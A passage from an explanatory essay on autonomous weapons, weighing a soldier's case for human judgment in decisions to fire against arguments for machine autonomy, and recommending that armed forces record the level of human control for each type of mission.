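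Some observers and former military officers want states to prepare for talks outside the convention, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Willing states could then agree on a treaty without unanimity, as they did for anti-personnel mines. The treaty wouldn't bind the United States, Russia or Israel unless they joined, but it could put pressure on them.

### Would a person or a machine do less harm?

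*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) makes a soldier's case for human judgment. In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was close. Ramos authorised his men to fire, but they shot at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

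Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But he wants machines to inform the decision to fire, not make it. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little they could misidentify. On a city street, a child crouching by the road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers judge which it is from behaviour and context. Ramos believes AI structurally can't replace this judgment, and that more data and computing power won't change that.

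Ramos's own story doesn't show that people judge better, since an experienced leader with several sources of information got it wrong. It better supports having a machine look for contradictions and a person who is accountable for the result. His claim about what AI can never do needs other evidence. Researchers could start by comparing soldiers and software on the same street scenes, but they would have to repeat the comparison as the software improved.

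The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could behave more ethically than soldiers in some situations. A robot doesn't need to protect its own life, so it can wait to identify a target when a frightened soldier might shoot first. Waiting helps only if the robot can then identify the target, an ability Ramos doubts, and if the commander is willing to lose robots.

Others argue that governments have a duty to take soldiers out of danger. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week, and that evacuating the wounded can take one to three days. In late 2025, armed Ukrainian ground robots held frontline positions for 45 days, but people controlled them from safe locations. A machine can therefore take a soldier's place at the front while a person still decides when to fire. The argument for letting the machine decide is stronger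 when the enemy can jam the radio link, or when waiting for a person would let an incoming drone through.

The Cipher Brief recommends that armed forces write a short statement for each type of mission, recording whether people are in, on or out of the loop, why, and what risks this creates. The statement would define "appropriate levels of human judgment" for that type of mission, and investigators could compare it with what operators had the time and information to do.
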